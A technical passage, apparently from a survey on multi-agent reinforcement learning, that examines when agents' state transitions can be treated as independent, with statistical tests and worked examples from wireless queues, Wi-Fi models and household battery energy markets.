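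This comparison does not detect common shocks. If one burst feeds both queues, an empty queue 1 fills with probability 0.125 whatever user 2 does, so the estimated distance is close to zero. The shock appears in the prediction errors instead. An agent's residual is its actual next state (1 for full, 0 for empty) minus the probability of "full" predicted from the joint state and joint action. If transitions are decoupled, different agents' residuals are uncorrelated. When both queues are empty and only a common burst can fill them, the residuals are identical. The prediction must use the joint state and action, because otherwise a collision that lowers both users' success rates would look like a common shock.

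Every step provides a pair of residuals, so this test needs little data. Detecting a correlation of 0.1 at 5% significance and 80% power takes about 780 steps. Correlating one agent's residuals with the other's at later steps is also worthwhile, because a lasting shock, such as bad weather, shows up there too.

Sahabandu and colleagues measure both kinds of dependence with one number, $\delta$. They also take the largest total variation distance, but they let the other agents' next states vary along with their current states and actions. If $\delta=0$, the agents' transitions multiply as the formula requires. However, $\delta$ does not account for how often bursts happen. In the burst example, queue 1 certainly fills if queue 2 fills and certainly stays empty if queue 2 does, so $\delta=1$ however rare bursts are. The total variation distance between the true joint distribution of the next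 states and the product of the individual distributions does account for frequency. If a burst arrives with probability $p$, that distance is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.22 for $p=0.125$ and 0.002 for $p=0.001$. A later section covers how much error a given dependence causes.

### How many steps the test needs

Suppose an analyst wants to distinguish a success rate of 0.80 from one of 0.75 at 5% significance and 80% power. The standard formula for two proportions gives

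$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.80\cdot0.20+0.75\cdot0.25)}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}100$$

observations per condition, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal quantiles for the significance level and the power. If both users transmit whenever their queues are full, each queue is full in 13.5% of steps and both are full in 1.8%. Collecting 1,100 collisions therefore takes roughly 60,000 steps. Transmissions without a collision accumulate more than six times as fast, and a test that uses all of them needs only about 670 collisions, or 37,000 steps.

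The number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so distinguishing 0.80 from 0.775 takes about 4,200 per condition. The number needed also grows with the number of comparisons. With ten agents, each with ten local states and two actions, testing every ordered pair of agents at each of the first agent's 20 state-action pairs requires 1,800 tests. If all transitions were decoupled, about 90 of these tests would give a false alarm at the 5% level. Dividing the significance level by 1,800 prevents most false alarms but raises the number needed for the original comparison to about 3,500 per condition.

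A non-significant difference does not establish independence. With 1,100 observations per condition and identical observed rates, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the true rates still extends to 0.033. Reporting that upper end is more useful than reporting only that the difference was not significant.

### Why the policies behind the data matter

If user 2 always waits, as in one equilibrium of the single-step transmission game, collisions never happen, so no amount of this data is enough to determine how a collision affects a queue. Competent agents often produce data like this because they have learned to avoid interactions that reduce their reward.

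Randomised actions fill the gap. In the table, user 1 always transmits when its queue is full, and only user 2's behaviour varies.

| User 2's behaviour | Steps in which user 1's packet meets a collision | Steps needed for 1,100 collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 0% | No number is enough |
| Waits, but chooses at random in 10% of steps | 0.7% | 163,000 |
| Transmits whenever its queue is full | 1.8% | 60,000 |
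| Flips a fair coin at every step | 6.8% | 16,000 |

Randomisation also removes a bias that collecting more data would not. Suppose the channel is good half the time, and a packet sent alone succeeds with probability 0.90 on a good channel and 0.70 on a bad one. A collision lowers either rate by 0.05. If user 2 senses the channel and transmits only when it is good, the recorded success rate is 0.85 with collisions and 0.70 without, so collisions appear to help. If user 2 instead flips a coin to decide whether to transmit, the rates are 0.75 and 0.80, which shows the true effect. Recording the channel's condition would not correct the bias in the original data, because there user 2 never transmits on a bad channel and never waits on a good one.

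*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) tested this in three simulated coordination tasks. Expert agents followed their usual policies, except that each took an independent random action with probability $\sigma$. A causal-discovery algorithm then inferred from the records which variables affect which. Its error fell steadily as $\sigma$ rose, but adding episodes at the same $\sigma$ hardly helped.

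The theoretical bound on prediction error implies that the data requirement grows as $\sigma^{-n}$ for $n$ agents, because all the agents must randomise at once to cover every joint action. At $\sigma=0.1$, four agents need 100 times as much data as two. A pairwise test avoids this growth because only two agents need to randomise together, but it can miss an influence that requires three agents acting together.

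Any policy that gives every action a positive probability can be used to test whether an action has any effect on another object's next state. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the action has no effect under one such policy, it has none under any policy. The choice of policy does affect how soon an effect becomes visible, as the table shows, and how many extra collisions the random transmissions cause. Ghosh and colleagues advise against uniformly random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer.

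### Published detection methods

Several groups have automated the search for interactions, mostly to speed up learning rather than to test a model. Spaan and Melo's work and Melo and Veloso's *Decentralized MDPs with sparse interactions* (2011) both assume that agents need to coordinate only in specific parts of the state space. In *Coordinated learning by exploiting sparse interaction in multiagent systems*, agents first collect statistics, then use them to find these parts themselves.

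De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé note in *Solving Delayed Coordination Problems in MAS* that an agent that considers the others only in states where a conflict is possible can learn over a much smaller space of states and actions. CQ-learning, an earlier method from the same group, finds these states with a t-test. An agent that has already learned its task alone checks whether its rewards in a given state now differ from those it used to receive. This is a poor test of decoupled transitions because it reacts to coupled rewards, which the model allows. In the transmission game, collisions would trigger it even though both queues behave as before. Checking the assumption would require the same kind of comparison on next states.

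Seitzer and colleagues do work with next states. For each state $s$ they estimate the mutual information between an action $A$ and the next state $S_j'$ of another object,

$$I(S_j';A\mid S=s)=\mathbb{E}_a\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(S_j'\mid s,a)\,\|\,P(S_j'\mid s)\big)\big].$$

One way to measure an action's influence on an object is to take the average divergence between the object's next-state distribution after a particular action and its distribution when the action is random. A neural network learns the transition probabilities. In a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up an object, the measure distinguished states where the arm could move the object from states where it could not, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97. This score is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. An earlier method based on a network's attention weights scored 0.46, and recording contacts scored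 0.79. The experiment had one robot and one object, and the correct answers came from a rule of thumb about how far the arm can move in a step. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same idea to test whether one agent's action affects another's next state.

Mutual information depends on how often each action occurs, so it can understate the effect of a rare action. For success rates of 0.80 and 0.75, it is about 0.0018 nats (the natural-logarithm unit) if user 2 transmits half the time, and more than twenty times smaller if user 2 transmits 1% of the time. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016) raises this problem for gene data, where a rare gene state may still matter biologically, and proposes replacing the observed frequencies with a uniform distribution. The total variation distance directly compares the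 outcome distributions under each action, so its true value does not depend on how often the actions occur, although the precision of its estimate does.

Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, infer which agents influence each other from observed state changes. One network predicts agent $j$'s action from $j$'s own state, and another also sees agent $i$'s state before and after the step. If the extra information cuts the uncertainty (entropy) about the action to less than 0.9 of its original value, the method records an influence of $j$ on $i$. These learned links determine which agents' rewards each agent learns from. On a foraging benchmark, one algorithm's average normalised score was 0.89 with this method, 0.66 when agents learned only from their own rewards, and 0.68 when they shared one total. The learned links did almost as well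 as links that Le and Ta specified from their knowledge of the game. The method brought no improvement on a set of simulated combat tasks.

The cutoff of 0.9 makes sense for choosing rewards but is too coarse for checking a model. Suppose user 2 transmits with probability 0.50 and a collision lowers the success rate from 0.80 to 0.75. When user 1's packet fails, the probability that user 2 transmitted rises only to 0.56. The uncertainty about user 2's action is still 0.99 of its original value, which is above the cutoff, so the method would record no influence. Le and Ta also warn that the method may fail where agents affect one another more through their states than through their actions, as with the robot that blocks a corridor by standing in it.

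*Causality Meets Locality* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) guarantees that a certain number of samples is sufficient to recover which variables matter for agents on a network whose transitions depend on their neighbours' states. That number grows almost linearly with the number of candidate variables and with the inverse square of the weakest influence's strength. The inverse-square dependence is the same as in the formula for two proportions. The result assumes faithfulness, meaning that no two influences cancel exactly. If a collision made packets fail more often but also triggered a stronger receiver setting that exactly compensated, the data would show no dependence on collisions, but the dependence would return if the receiver changed.

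Any of these methods can miss delayed influences if the analysis covers too short a history. Ghosh and colleagues modified one of their tasks so that a door opened three steps after an agent pressed its switch. Their algorithm found none of the true links for this mechanism with a history of fewer than three steps, and about 60% of them with three or more. An analyst who suspects something like the shared buffer should therefore also sort agent 1's transitions by what agent 2 did several steps earlier.

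## Wireless channels: when queues are independent and when they are not

Whether transmitters on a shared channel have independent queues depends mainly on what each one does with a failed packet. If it discards the packet, its queue gets shorter regardless of what the others did. If it keeps the packet and tries again, interference from the others keeps its queue long. Both kinds of model exist, and some descriptions mix the two.

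### A power-control game with independent queues

*Constrained Stochastic Games in Wireless Networks* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2007) studies mobile terminals that send packets to one access point in fixed time slots. Mobile $i$'s local state consists of the condition $y_i$ of its radio channel and the number $q_i$ of packets in its buffer, which holds at most $B_i$. The channel follows a Markov chain that the mobile cannot influence. In the numerical examples, the channel condition is an integer from 0 to $L-1$ that changes by at most one per slot. A fraction $y_i/(L-1)$ of the mobile's power gets through, so none does when $y_i = 0$.

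In each slot, the mobile chooses a power level $p_i$, where 0 means silence. It also decides whether to accept new packets from its own applications ($c_i=1$) or reject them ($c_i=0$). If $\gamma_i$ packets arrive and $w_i$ packets leave, the next queue length is

$$q_i'=\min\big([q_i+c_i\gamma_i-w_i]^+,\;B_i\big),$$

where $[x]^+$ is the larger of $x$ and 0. The number of departures $w_i$ is 1 if the mobile has a packet and transmits at any positive power, and 0 otherwise.

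The other mobiles matter only through the signal-to-interference ratio,

$$\mathrm{SIR}_i=\frac{g_i(y_i)\,p_i}{N_0+\sum_{j\ne i,\;q_j>0}\kappa_{ij}\,g_j(y_j)\,p_j},$$

where $g_i(y_i)$ is the fraction of power that gets through, $N_0$ is background noise, and $\kappa_{ij}$ measures how strongly mobile $j$'s signal disturbs mobile $i$'s. Mobile $i$'s reward in the slot is $\log_2(1+\mathrm{SIR}_i)$, an upper bound on its throughput, or zero if its buffer is empty. Each mobile maximises its long-run average reward subject to a limit on its average power. A second limit, on its average queue length, keeps delays short.

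Suppose, for example, that $N_0=1$, $\kappa_{ij}=1$, and two mobiles have perfect channels and packets to send. A mobile that transmits alone at power 2 receives a reward of $\log_2 3\approx1.58$. If both transmit at power 2, each receives $\log_2(1+2/3)\approx0.74$. In both cases, exactly one packet leaves the buffer of each mobile that transmits.

The queues evolve independently in this model because the mobiles never retransmit packets. A packet leaves the buffer when the mobile sends it, even if interference makes it unreadable, so interference only lowers the throughput in the reward. A common shock, such as a lorry that blocks the signals of two neighbouring mobiles at once, would still violate the product formula.

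The rule also affects how a mobile should behave when it is alone, because each packet gives it only one chance to earn throughput. Even without limits on power or delay, transmitting at every opportunity is not optimal. In one example with 11 channel conditions and a packet arriving in 10% of slots, a mobile that always transmits has an average throughput of 0.25, while the optimal policy, which waits for a good channel, averages 0.30. The optimal policy becomes less selective as the buffer fills.

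Discarding failed packets makes sense for data that quickly lose their value, such as live speech. It is harder to defend for the traffic that Altman and colleagues consider, which they call elastic because the sender can adjust its rate. File transfers, the usual example, need every packet. If software above the radio layer resends lost packets, they re-enter the buffer as new arrivals. The number of arrivals $\gamma_i$ then depends on past interference, so the queues are coupled.

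### Selfish and cooperative results

With independent queues, each mobile's best response is again the solution of a linear program over its own states. In the two-player example, each mobile has four channel conditions and a buffer that holds up to seven packets, which gives it 32 local states. Power levels go up to 5, average power is limited to 2, and a packet arrives with probability 0.5 in each slot.

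At the selfish equilibrium each mobile's throughput is 0.69616, for a total of 1.39231. When both mobiles maximise the total instead, it rises by only 0.4%, to 1.39726. The cooperative policies are best replies to each other but not necessarily the best possible pair, so selfishness may reduce throughput by more than this comparison suggests.

Coordinating the mobiles helps more than giving them a shared goal. In another version, the access point sends both mobiles a signal that alternates between 1 and 2, and the cooperating mobiles take turns, so they never transmit at the same time. Their total is 1.49294, about 7% higher than without the signal, even under a tighter power limit of 1.8. The signal is a common state, so the queues remain independent given the signal's sequence of values.

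Selfish mobiles also benefit from a signal, reaching 0.8168 each. Part of this gain comes from a better receiver, because in that version the access point also uses the signal to choose which packet to decode first, then subtracts the decoded packet before reading the other.

### What changes if failed packets stay in the queue

Jordan and Kamgarpour present wireless networks as a natural application of decoupled dynamics. They describe a user's queue as changing with new arrivals and the success of the user's transmissions. They say that simultaneous high-power transmissions make success less likely, but that the queues are independent "under standard modeling assumptions".

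These statements conflict if a failed packet stays in the queue, because user 2's transmission then makes queue 1 more likely to stay full. They are consistent if the packet leaves the queue whether or not the transmission succeeds. The 2007 model, from one of the two networking papers cited as examples, uses this rule.

Their simulated transmission game avoids the conflict in a different way. Failed packets stay in the queue, but a collision lowers only the users' rewards, not their chances of success. This could describe a channel where each step leaves time for several attempts, so that a collision wastes energy but rarely prevents delivery. It does not describe a channel where colliding packets are lost.

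The effect of real collisions is easy to calculate if both users transmit whenever they hold a packet. The pair of queues is then a Markov chain with four states, and its transition probabilities differ between versions of the game only when both queues are full.

| Queues now | Both empty next | Only queue 1 full next | Only queue 2 full next | Both full next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both empty | 0.766 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.016 |
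| Only queue 1 full | 0.700 | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| Only queue 2 full | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| Both full, success 0.8 each | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| Both full, success 0.2 each | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.640 |
| Both full, success 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The success rate of 0.2 is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the two packets succeed or fail independently when both users transmit. The state with both queues full lasts about one step on average at the original game's rate of 0.8 and 2.8 steps at 0.2, and it never ends at 0.

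| Success rate when both transmit | A given queue is full | Both are full | Square of the first percentage | Average reward per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.514 |
| 0.2 | 16.6% | 4.8% | 2.8% | 0.508 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.300 |

If the queues were independent, the probability that both are full would be the square in the fourth column. At a success rate of 0.2, that would be 2.8%, but the actual probability is 4.8%. One user's state therefore helps predict the other's. Queue 2 is full 28.6% of the time when queue 1 is full, but only 14.2% of the time when queue 1 is empty.

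A user can also no longer plan by averaging its reward over the other user's behaviour, because its own transmissions may keep the other's packet in the queue and so make a later collision more likely.

If colliding packets always fail, both queues eventually become full and stay full. Starting from two empty queues, this takes 56 steps on average. From then on, each user gets 0.30 per step, although it could get 0.50 by never transmitting. Sending every packet at once is therefore not an equilibrium here, although it is the equilibrium when the queues are independent. Under the independent model, the predicted average reward would be 0.514 instead of 0.30.

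### Interacting queues in ALOHA

Queueing theorists have studied this kind of coupling for decades, mostly for ALOHA, an early protocol for sharing a radio channel. Bordenave, McDonald and Proutiere (2008), in *Asymptotic stability region of slotted-Aloha*, consider $N$ users with unlimited buffers. In each slot, a user with packets transmits with a fixed probability $p_i$. The transmission succeeds only if nobody else transmits, and colliding packets stay in their buffers. The paper studies which arrival rates $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$ the system can sustain without the queues growing for ever, a question that Tsybakov and Mikhailov raised in 1979 and that was still open in 2008 for more than a few users.

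For two users there is an exact answer. The system is stable if

$$\lambda_1<p_1(1-p_2)\quad\text{and}\quad\lambda_2<p_2\Big(1-\frac{\lambda_1}{1-p_2}\Big),$$

or if the same holds with the users swapped. The first inequality says that user 1 can keep up even if user 2 always has a packet. In that case, user 1 has packets a fraction $\lambda_1/(p_1(1-p_2))$ of the time, and the second inequality gives the service that this leaves for user 2. If both users transmit with probability 0.5 and $\lambda_1=0.1$, user 2 can sustain any rate below 0.4. If user 1 always had packets, the limit would be 0.25. If both users always transmit when they can, as in the example above, $1-p_2=0$ and no positive arrival rate is sustainable.

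With three users, the service that one queue receives depends on how often each of the other two is empty and how often both are. Those probabilities depend on the details of the arrival process as well as its average rate. Researchers have characterised the stable region for three users when each receives at most one packet per slot, independently over time. Bordenave and colleagues report that no explicit exact condition is available for other arrival processes or for more than three users.

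They propose an approximation that treats the queues as independent. If user $i$ has packets a fraction $\rho_i$ of the time, its arrival rate must satisfy

$$\lambda_i=\rho_i\,p_i\prod_{k\ne i}(1-\rho_k p_k),$$

and the system reaches the edge of stability when the first $\rho_i$ reaches 1. They prove that the error disappears as the number of users grows, provided that each user's transmission probability shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. A single user then has little effect on any other.

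The approximation is also exact for two users, even though their queues may not be independent. At the edge of stability, one of the two users always has a packet, so its state is constant and cannot be correlated with the other's. Away from the edge, the queues can be correlated, as they are in the transmission game with collisions. The approximation can therefore correctly predict how much traffic the system can carry while mispredicting how often both queues are full.

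### Testing the decoupling hypothesis in Wi-Fi

Under the 802.11 (Wi-Fi) standards, each station waits a random number of time slots before it transmits. After a collision, it draws its next wait from a range twice as wide, and after a success it returns to the original range. The number of doublings, called the backoff stage, is part of the station's local state. Other stations' transmissions cause the collisions that change this state, so the protocol itself couples the stations' transitions.

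Most mathematical models of Wi-Fi rely on a "decoupling assumption" that goes back to Bianchi's work around 2000. It assumes that each station's transmissions collide with a constant probability, regardless of the station's past. The modeller sets this probability to be consistent with how often the other stations transmit.

This is weaker than assuming decoupled transitions, because other stations can still affect a station, though only through a constant average. For fixed policies, each station then behaves like a separate Markov chain. But if one station changes its policy, the collision probability of the others changes, and so do their transition laws. Finding an equilibrium therefore requires recalculating these laws for every deviation, so the results about potential games and averaged rewards do not apply.

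The transmission game with a success rate of 0.2 for collisions shows how the approximation works. Let $f$ be the probability that a queue is full, and assume that the other queue is full with the same probability at every transmission. The average success rate is then $0.8-0.6f$, and balancing arrivals against departures gives

$$f=\frac{0.125}{0.125+0.8-0.6f}.$$

The approximation gives $f=0.150$ for one queue, slightly below the true value of 0.166, but it implies a 2.2% probability that both queues are full, less than half the true 4.8%.

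If colliding packets always fail, the 0.6 in the equation becomes 0.8. The equation then has two solutions, 0.156 and 1. Only the second describes the long run, but repeated substitution from any starting value below 1 converges to 0.156. The approximation would therefore predict a light load on a channel that in fact ends up blocked.

*On the Asymptotic Validity of the Decoupling Assumption* (Cho, Le Boudec and Jiang, 2011) examines when stations in very large Wi-Fi networks can be treated as independent. Over a limited period, the stations do become independent as their number grows, but in the long run they may not. In one example, the equation for the collision probability has three solutions, and the network stays near one of them for a very long time before suddenly jumping to another. In another example, with two classes of stations, the equation has only one solution, but the network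 oscillates around it forever. A unique solution therefore does not prove that the independence approximation is valid.

They also give a sufficient condition for networks in which all $N$ stations use the same settings. The approximation is valid in the limit of many stations if, at every backoff stage, each station transmits in a slot with probability at most $1/N$. Like the ALOHA result, this covers many stations that each place a small demand on the channel.

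Malone, Dangerfield and Leith tested the approximation for ordinary numbers of stations in *Verification of Common 802.11 MAC Model Assumptions* (2007). They measured collisions in a network of standard hardware and found that the collision probability was not constant. With two stations and light traffic, first attempts rarely collided because the other station usually had nothing to send. But after a collision, both stations held a packet and started waiting at the same moment, so they collided again with a probability of about 1/64.

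Even so, such repeated collisions were rare, and the models predicted throughput well once the researchers replaced the standard's collision timing with the timing they measured. The remaining error was largest with two stations, where the stations' states depend on each other most strongly. Malone and colleagues caution that predictions of variances or whole distributions may be less reliable than predictions of averages.

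Huang, Duffy and Malone, in *On the Validity of IEEE 802.11 MAC Modeling Hypotheses* (2010), tested the assumptions individually in experiments lasting two to four hours on networks of two, five and ten stations. When every station always had a packet to send, the collision probability was nearly the same at each backoff stage, and successive outcomes were almost uncorrelated. The same was roughly true for stations whose buffers held only three packets. A statistical test rejected independence in all cases, but with so much data, the test detects deviations that hardly affect predictions.

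The assumption about queues was much less accurate. Models of stations with large buffers usually assume that, after a successful transmission, the probability that another packet is waiting does not depend on how many collisions the sent packet had. In the experiments, this probability rose steeply with the number of collisions. One would expect this, because a packet that collides spends longer at the head of the queue while more packets arrive behind it. Other stations' transmissions therefore lengthen a station's queue, an influence that decoupled transitions rule out.

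How much this error matters depends on how the load is divided among stations. *On a Buffering Hypothesis in 802.11 Analytic Models* (Huang and Duffy, 2009) compared two models of ten stations. One used the queue assumption, and the other let the probability of a waiting packet depend on the number of collisions. When all stations had the same load, both models predicted the simulated throughput very accurately. When one station had 30 times the load of each of the others, only the second model remained accurate. Many researchers had checked their models only with equal loads, where the error has little effect on the predictions.

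A similar weakness appears in communication over power lines, where stations also wait for random times before they transmit. *How CSMA/CA With Deferral Affects Performance and Dynamics in Power-Line Communications* (2016) compares simulations with a model that uses the decoupling assumption. It finds the assumption substantially less accurate for a traffic class with long waiting times when there are few stations, because those waiting times couple the stations more strongly.

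### Wireless states that interference cannot change

Some wireless models do not need a rule about failed packets, because interference cannot affect the local state. *Stochastic Population Games with individual independent states and coupled constraints* (Tembine, Altman and colleagues, 2008) uses the battery level as the state. A mobile chooses its transmission power according to its battery level, and the battery recharges from sources such as sun or wind. Transmitting drains the battery whether or not the packet gets through, and the signal-to-interference ratio affects only the reward. The main threat to independence is weather that recharges many batteries at once. Retransmission is another threat, because a mobile that resends failed packets uses more of its battery when other mobiles are active.

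Another option is to assume that every user always has something to send, a condition known as saturation. *Foundation Model-Aided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Random Access Network Optimization* (2026) assumes this for devices that send data to one access point. A device whose packet collides tries again later, but its buffer is never empty, so collisions don't change whether it has a packet. This works as long as the reward counts only delivered packets. If the reward also depended on how long a packet had waited, the waiting time would become part of the state, and collisions would affect it.

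Even under saturation, the devices' observations are not independent. Each device learns something about what the others are doing when it listens to the channel before transmitting, and again when a missing acknowledgement indicates that its packet collided.

*Cooperative MARL-Based Energy-Efficient Power Control for Two-Hop Relaying Networks* (2026) also leaves out the queue. In this relay model, each agent sees slightly outdated information about its own radio channels and chooses a power level. The power choices do not affect later channel states, so the assumption of decoupled transitions holds. It matters little, however, because without a limit on long-run power each slot is a separate one-shot problem. The observations are not independent either, because the relays act after the source and can know its transmit power.

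### Queues in recent work on learning

Recent theory often includes the queue in the model but assumes that interference does not affect it. Etesami names wireless communication as a natural application of independent chains. The assumption fits a network whose transmitters discard failed packets, or one in which interference increases energy use but does not delay delivery. A guarantee for independent chains does not cover a network that keeps packets in the queue after a collision.

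Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, couple the transitions instead of the rewards. Each agent's next state depends on its own action and its neighbours' states, while its reward depends only on its own state and action. They test their learning method on a simulated wireless access network in which agents have limited transmission budgets.

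The joint transition probability is still a product with one factor per agent:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_i P_i(s_i'\mid s_{N_i},a_i),$$

where $s_{N_i}$ contains the states of agent $i$ and its neighbours. This looks like the formula for decoupled transitions, but it only says that no common shock affects several agents within the same step. Neighbours can still influence one another, and their states become correlated over time. Someone who checks a paper's assumptions must therefore look at what each factor depends on as well as at the product sign.

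The formula also leaves out the neighbours' current actions. A collision depends on whether the neighbours transmit now, so the formula can represent collisions only if the neighbours' states determine whether they transmit. In the transmission game, they do if every user always transmits when its queue is full, but not if users sometimes wait. A more general formula lets each factor depend on the neighbours' actions too.

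Dai and colleagues treat the coupling explicitly, but the policies they study use the states of nearby agents, and the agents exchange estimates of one another's policies while they learn. Users who see only their own queues could not run this method. It also looks for policies that satisfy the first-order conditions of a shared optimisation problem, so it guarantees neither a Nash equilibrium nor the best joint policy.

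## Energy markets: independent batteries, common weather and shared wires

The assumption of decoupled transitions seems to fit household batteries better than packet queues. A neighbour's purchase may raise the price of power, but it does not drain anyone else's battery. The assumption can still fail, either because the same weather charges many batteries at once or because neighbouring houses share wires that can carry only so much power.

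### The household game

A prosumer is a household that both produces and consumes electricity. Etesami, Saad and colleagues (2016; journal version 2018), in *Stochastic Games for Smart Grid Energy Management with Prospect Prosumers*, model prosumers who each own a battery and a renewable source and who buy extra energy from one utility company. Household $i$'s local state is the energy $S_i$ in its battery. At each step the household chooses how much energy to consume, $L_i$, and how much to buy, $D_i$. Its panels or turbine add a random amount $G_i$, net of what the battery loses by itself. The next battery level is

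$$S_i'=\min\big\{[S_i+G_i+D_i-L_i]^+,\;S_i^{\max}\big\}.$$

Each household's payoff is its satisfaction from consumption minus its bill, $D_i\,p_i(D)$, where the unit price $p_i$ depends on everyone's purchases $D$. Households cannot sell energy back. Suppose a battery holds 2 units, and the household generates 1, buys none and uses 2. The battery ends with 1 unit whatever the neighbours do. The neighbours' purchases affect the price but not the battery level, so the transitions are decoupled if the amounts generated, $G_i$, are independent across households.

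The paper allows for households that misjudge probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains, as in prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk. Each household can still find its best response by solving a linear program over its own occupancy measures, and an equilibrium in stationary policies exists.

The households can also find an approximate equilibrium without seeing one another's batteries. Each one repeatedly draws a random policy, compares it with a finite list of alternatives, and sends the utility one bit indicating whether it is satisfied. The search stops when every household is satisfied. In a simulation with three households, each with three battery levels and two consumption levels, this took 27 rounds. All households must draw good policies in the same round, so the search probably slows sharply as their number grows.

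### A demand-response market with one shared state

Not every energy game has this structure. Jordan and Kamgarpour name demand-response markets, which pay consumers to use less power during shortages, as a case where the rewards have a potential at each step. Their source is *Multi-Agent Learning via Markov Potential Games in Marketplaces for Distributed Energy Resources* (Narasimha, Lee and colleagues, 2022), where the state is one number for the whole grid, from 0 (severe shortage) to 4 (ample supply). Two participants each offer a reduction $a_i$ between 0 and 4. With probability 0.9 the next state is $a_1+a_2-w$, where $w$ is a random disturbance that includes the weather, and otherwise it is purely random, so each offer affects the state that both participants face. The participants have no local states, so the step-by-step test for a potential, which varies one agent's own state, does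 not apply.

Narasimha and colleagues rely on other conditions. One requires that the reward be the sum of a state part and an action part, and that the next state depend only on the actions. The action part must also have a potential, as must the expected state part at the next step. A second condition covers states that no action affects, such as the weather.

The demand-response example does not clearly meet the first condition. Its stated reward multiplies each offer by an amount that depends on the state, so it does not split into two parts, but the stated potential function matches a reward that does. In the simulation, both participants offered the most during the worst shortage and the least when supply was ample. A reward that split into two parts would give them no direct reason to do this, which suggests that the simulated game does not meet the condition. Learning still converged,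 and on a synthetic model of the Texas grid the learned policies lowered average wholesale prices compared with offering nothing. These results come from a market with one shared state, so they are not evidence about independent batteries.

### Batteries under the same clouds

Etesami and colleagues assume that generation is independent across households and over time, and they give three reasons. The first is that wind speeds often follow known distributions, but this concerns only a single site. The second is that weather three to four days apart is roughly independent, which counts against the assumption if a step lasts an hour or a day. The third is that households far from each other probably face independent conditions. This is the only reason that concerns different households, and they give no measurement to support it.

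Among later papers, Etesami's (2026) describes the model as particularly suitable when users are far enough apart, and Jordan and Kamgarpour's includes the same condition. *Nonstationary Discounted Stochastic Games under Prospect Theory* (2024) goes further and treats generation as independent whenever the generators are of different types. That assumption can fail, because a storm may cut solar output while raising wind output, and negative dependence also violates the product formula.

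For solar power, distance may help less than these papers suggest. Feng and Liu (2025), in *Decentralized Integration of Grid Edge Resources into Wholesale Electricity Markets*, point out that wind power benefits from varied conditions across a region, whereas solar panels everywhere produce by day and stop in the evening. A model can account for this daily cycle by including the time of day, but shared cloud cover can still break the decoupling assumption. Analysts should therefore measure the correlation between households' deviations from the output expected for that hour and season, using the model's time step.

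Suppose sunny and cloudy days are equally likely, and an empty battery fills with probability 0.9 on a sunny day and 0.1 on a cloudy one. Each battery fills with probability 0.5, whatever the other household does, so the dependence level is 0. But two empty batteries both fill with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, not the 0.25 that the product formula gives.

The error grows with the number of households. If each household's output has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total is

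$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N G_i\Big)=N\sigma^2\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big].$$

Independence predicts $N\sigma^2$, so the factor in square brackets is the error.

| Correlation between households | Error factor, 100 households | Error factor, 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 10.99 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 100.9 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 |

Living far apart is therefore not enough, because the correlation between households has to be small compared with $1/N$. Testing one pair of households would not settle this, since detecting a correlation of 0.01 takes about 78,000 steps, or nine years of hourly data. Comparing the variance of the total with the sum of the individual variances is much easier. If the variance of the total is twice that sum, about 30 independent observations are usually enough to detect the difference.

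How much this error affects costs depends on the cost function. In the model of Etesami and colleagues, the utility must choose how much energy to supply before it knows the demand, and part of its cost is proportional to the squared gap between supply and demand. If it supplies the expected demand, the expected penalty is proportional to the variance of total demand. With 100 households whose purchases have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the independent model understates this penalty by a factor of 50.5.

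The error is much smaller if the cost is proportional to the square of the total itself, because most of the expected cost then comes from the average total. Suppose each of the 100 households buys 10 kWh a day on average, with a standard deviation of 4 kWh. The expected square of the total is 1,001,600 if the households are independent and 1,080,800 if the correlation between them is 0.5, a difference of 8%.

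Even then, individual households may plan badly. Suppose the price is proportional to total purchases, and one household needs 4 kWh more than usual. If purchases follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.5, this household should expect each of the other 99 to need 2 kWh more. The expected total is 1,202 kWh, compared with 1,004 under independence, so the expected price is about 20% higher. A household that assumes independence therefore undervalues energy stored for cloudy days.

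The effect can also go the other way. In their simulations, Etesami and colleagues set each household's unit price in proportion to its share of all purchases, $p_i=\alpha D_i/\sum_j D_j$. This price falls when the others buy more, so a household pays less on a day that is cloudy for everyone than on a day that is cloudy only at its own house.

They also simulate a market with a growing number of households. Payoffs settle down if households judge them by their expected value, but not under prospect theory. They suggest that payoffs settle in the first case because independent generation makes the aggregate predictable. With a correlation of 0.5, the aggregate would stay unpredictable, since the standard deviation of average output stays above $0.7\sigma$ however many households join. They add that their results extend to correlated generation if each household's battery has a unique long-run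 distribution under every stationary policy. Their proof does not support this, because it multiplies the households' probabilities together. That step requires the joint distribution to be a product, which a unique long-run distribution for each battery does not guarantee.

In Feng and Liu's model, a household's net load (its demand minus its solar output) is the sum of a local weather term, which it shares with similar households nearby, and its own noise. The battery charges or discharges by exactly the amount the household chooses, and the grid supplies or absorbs the rest. The weather therefore affects only the bill, not the battery, so the transitions are decoupled even though nearby households share weather.

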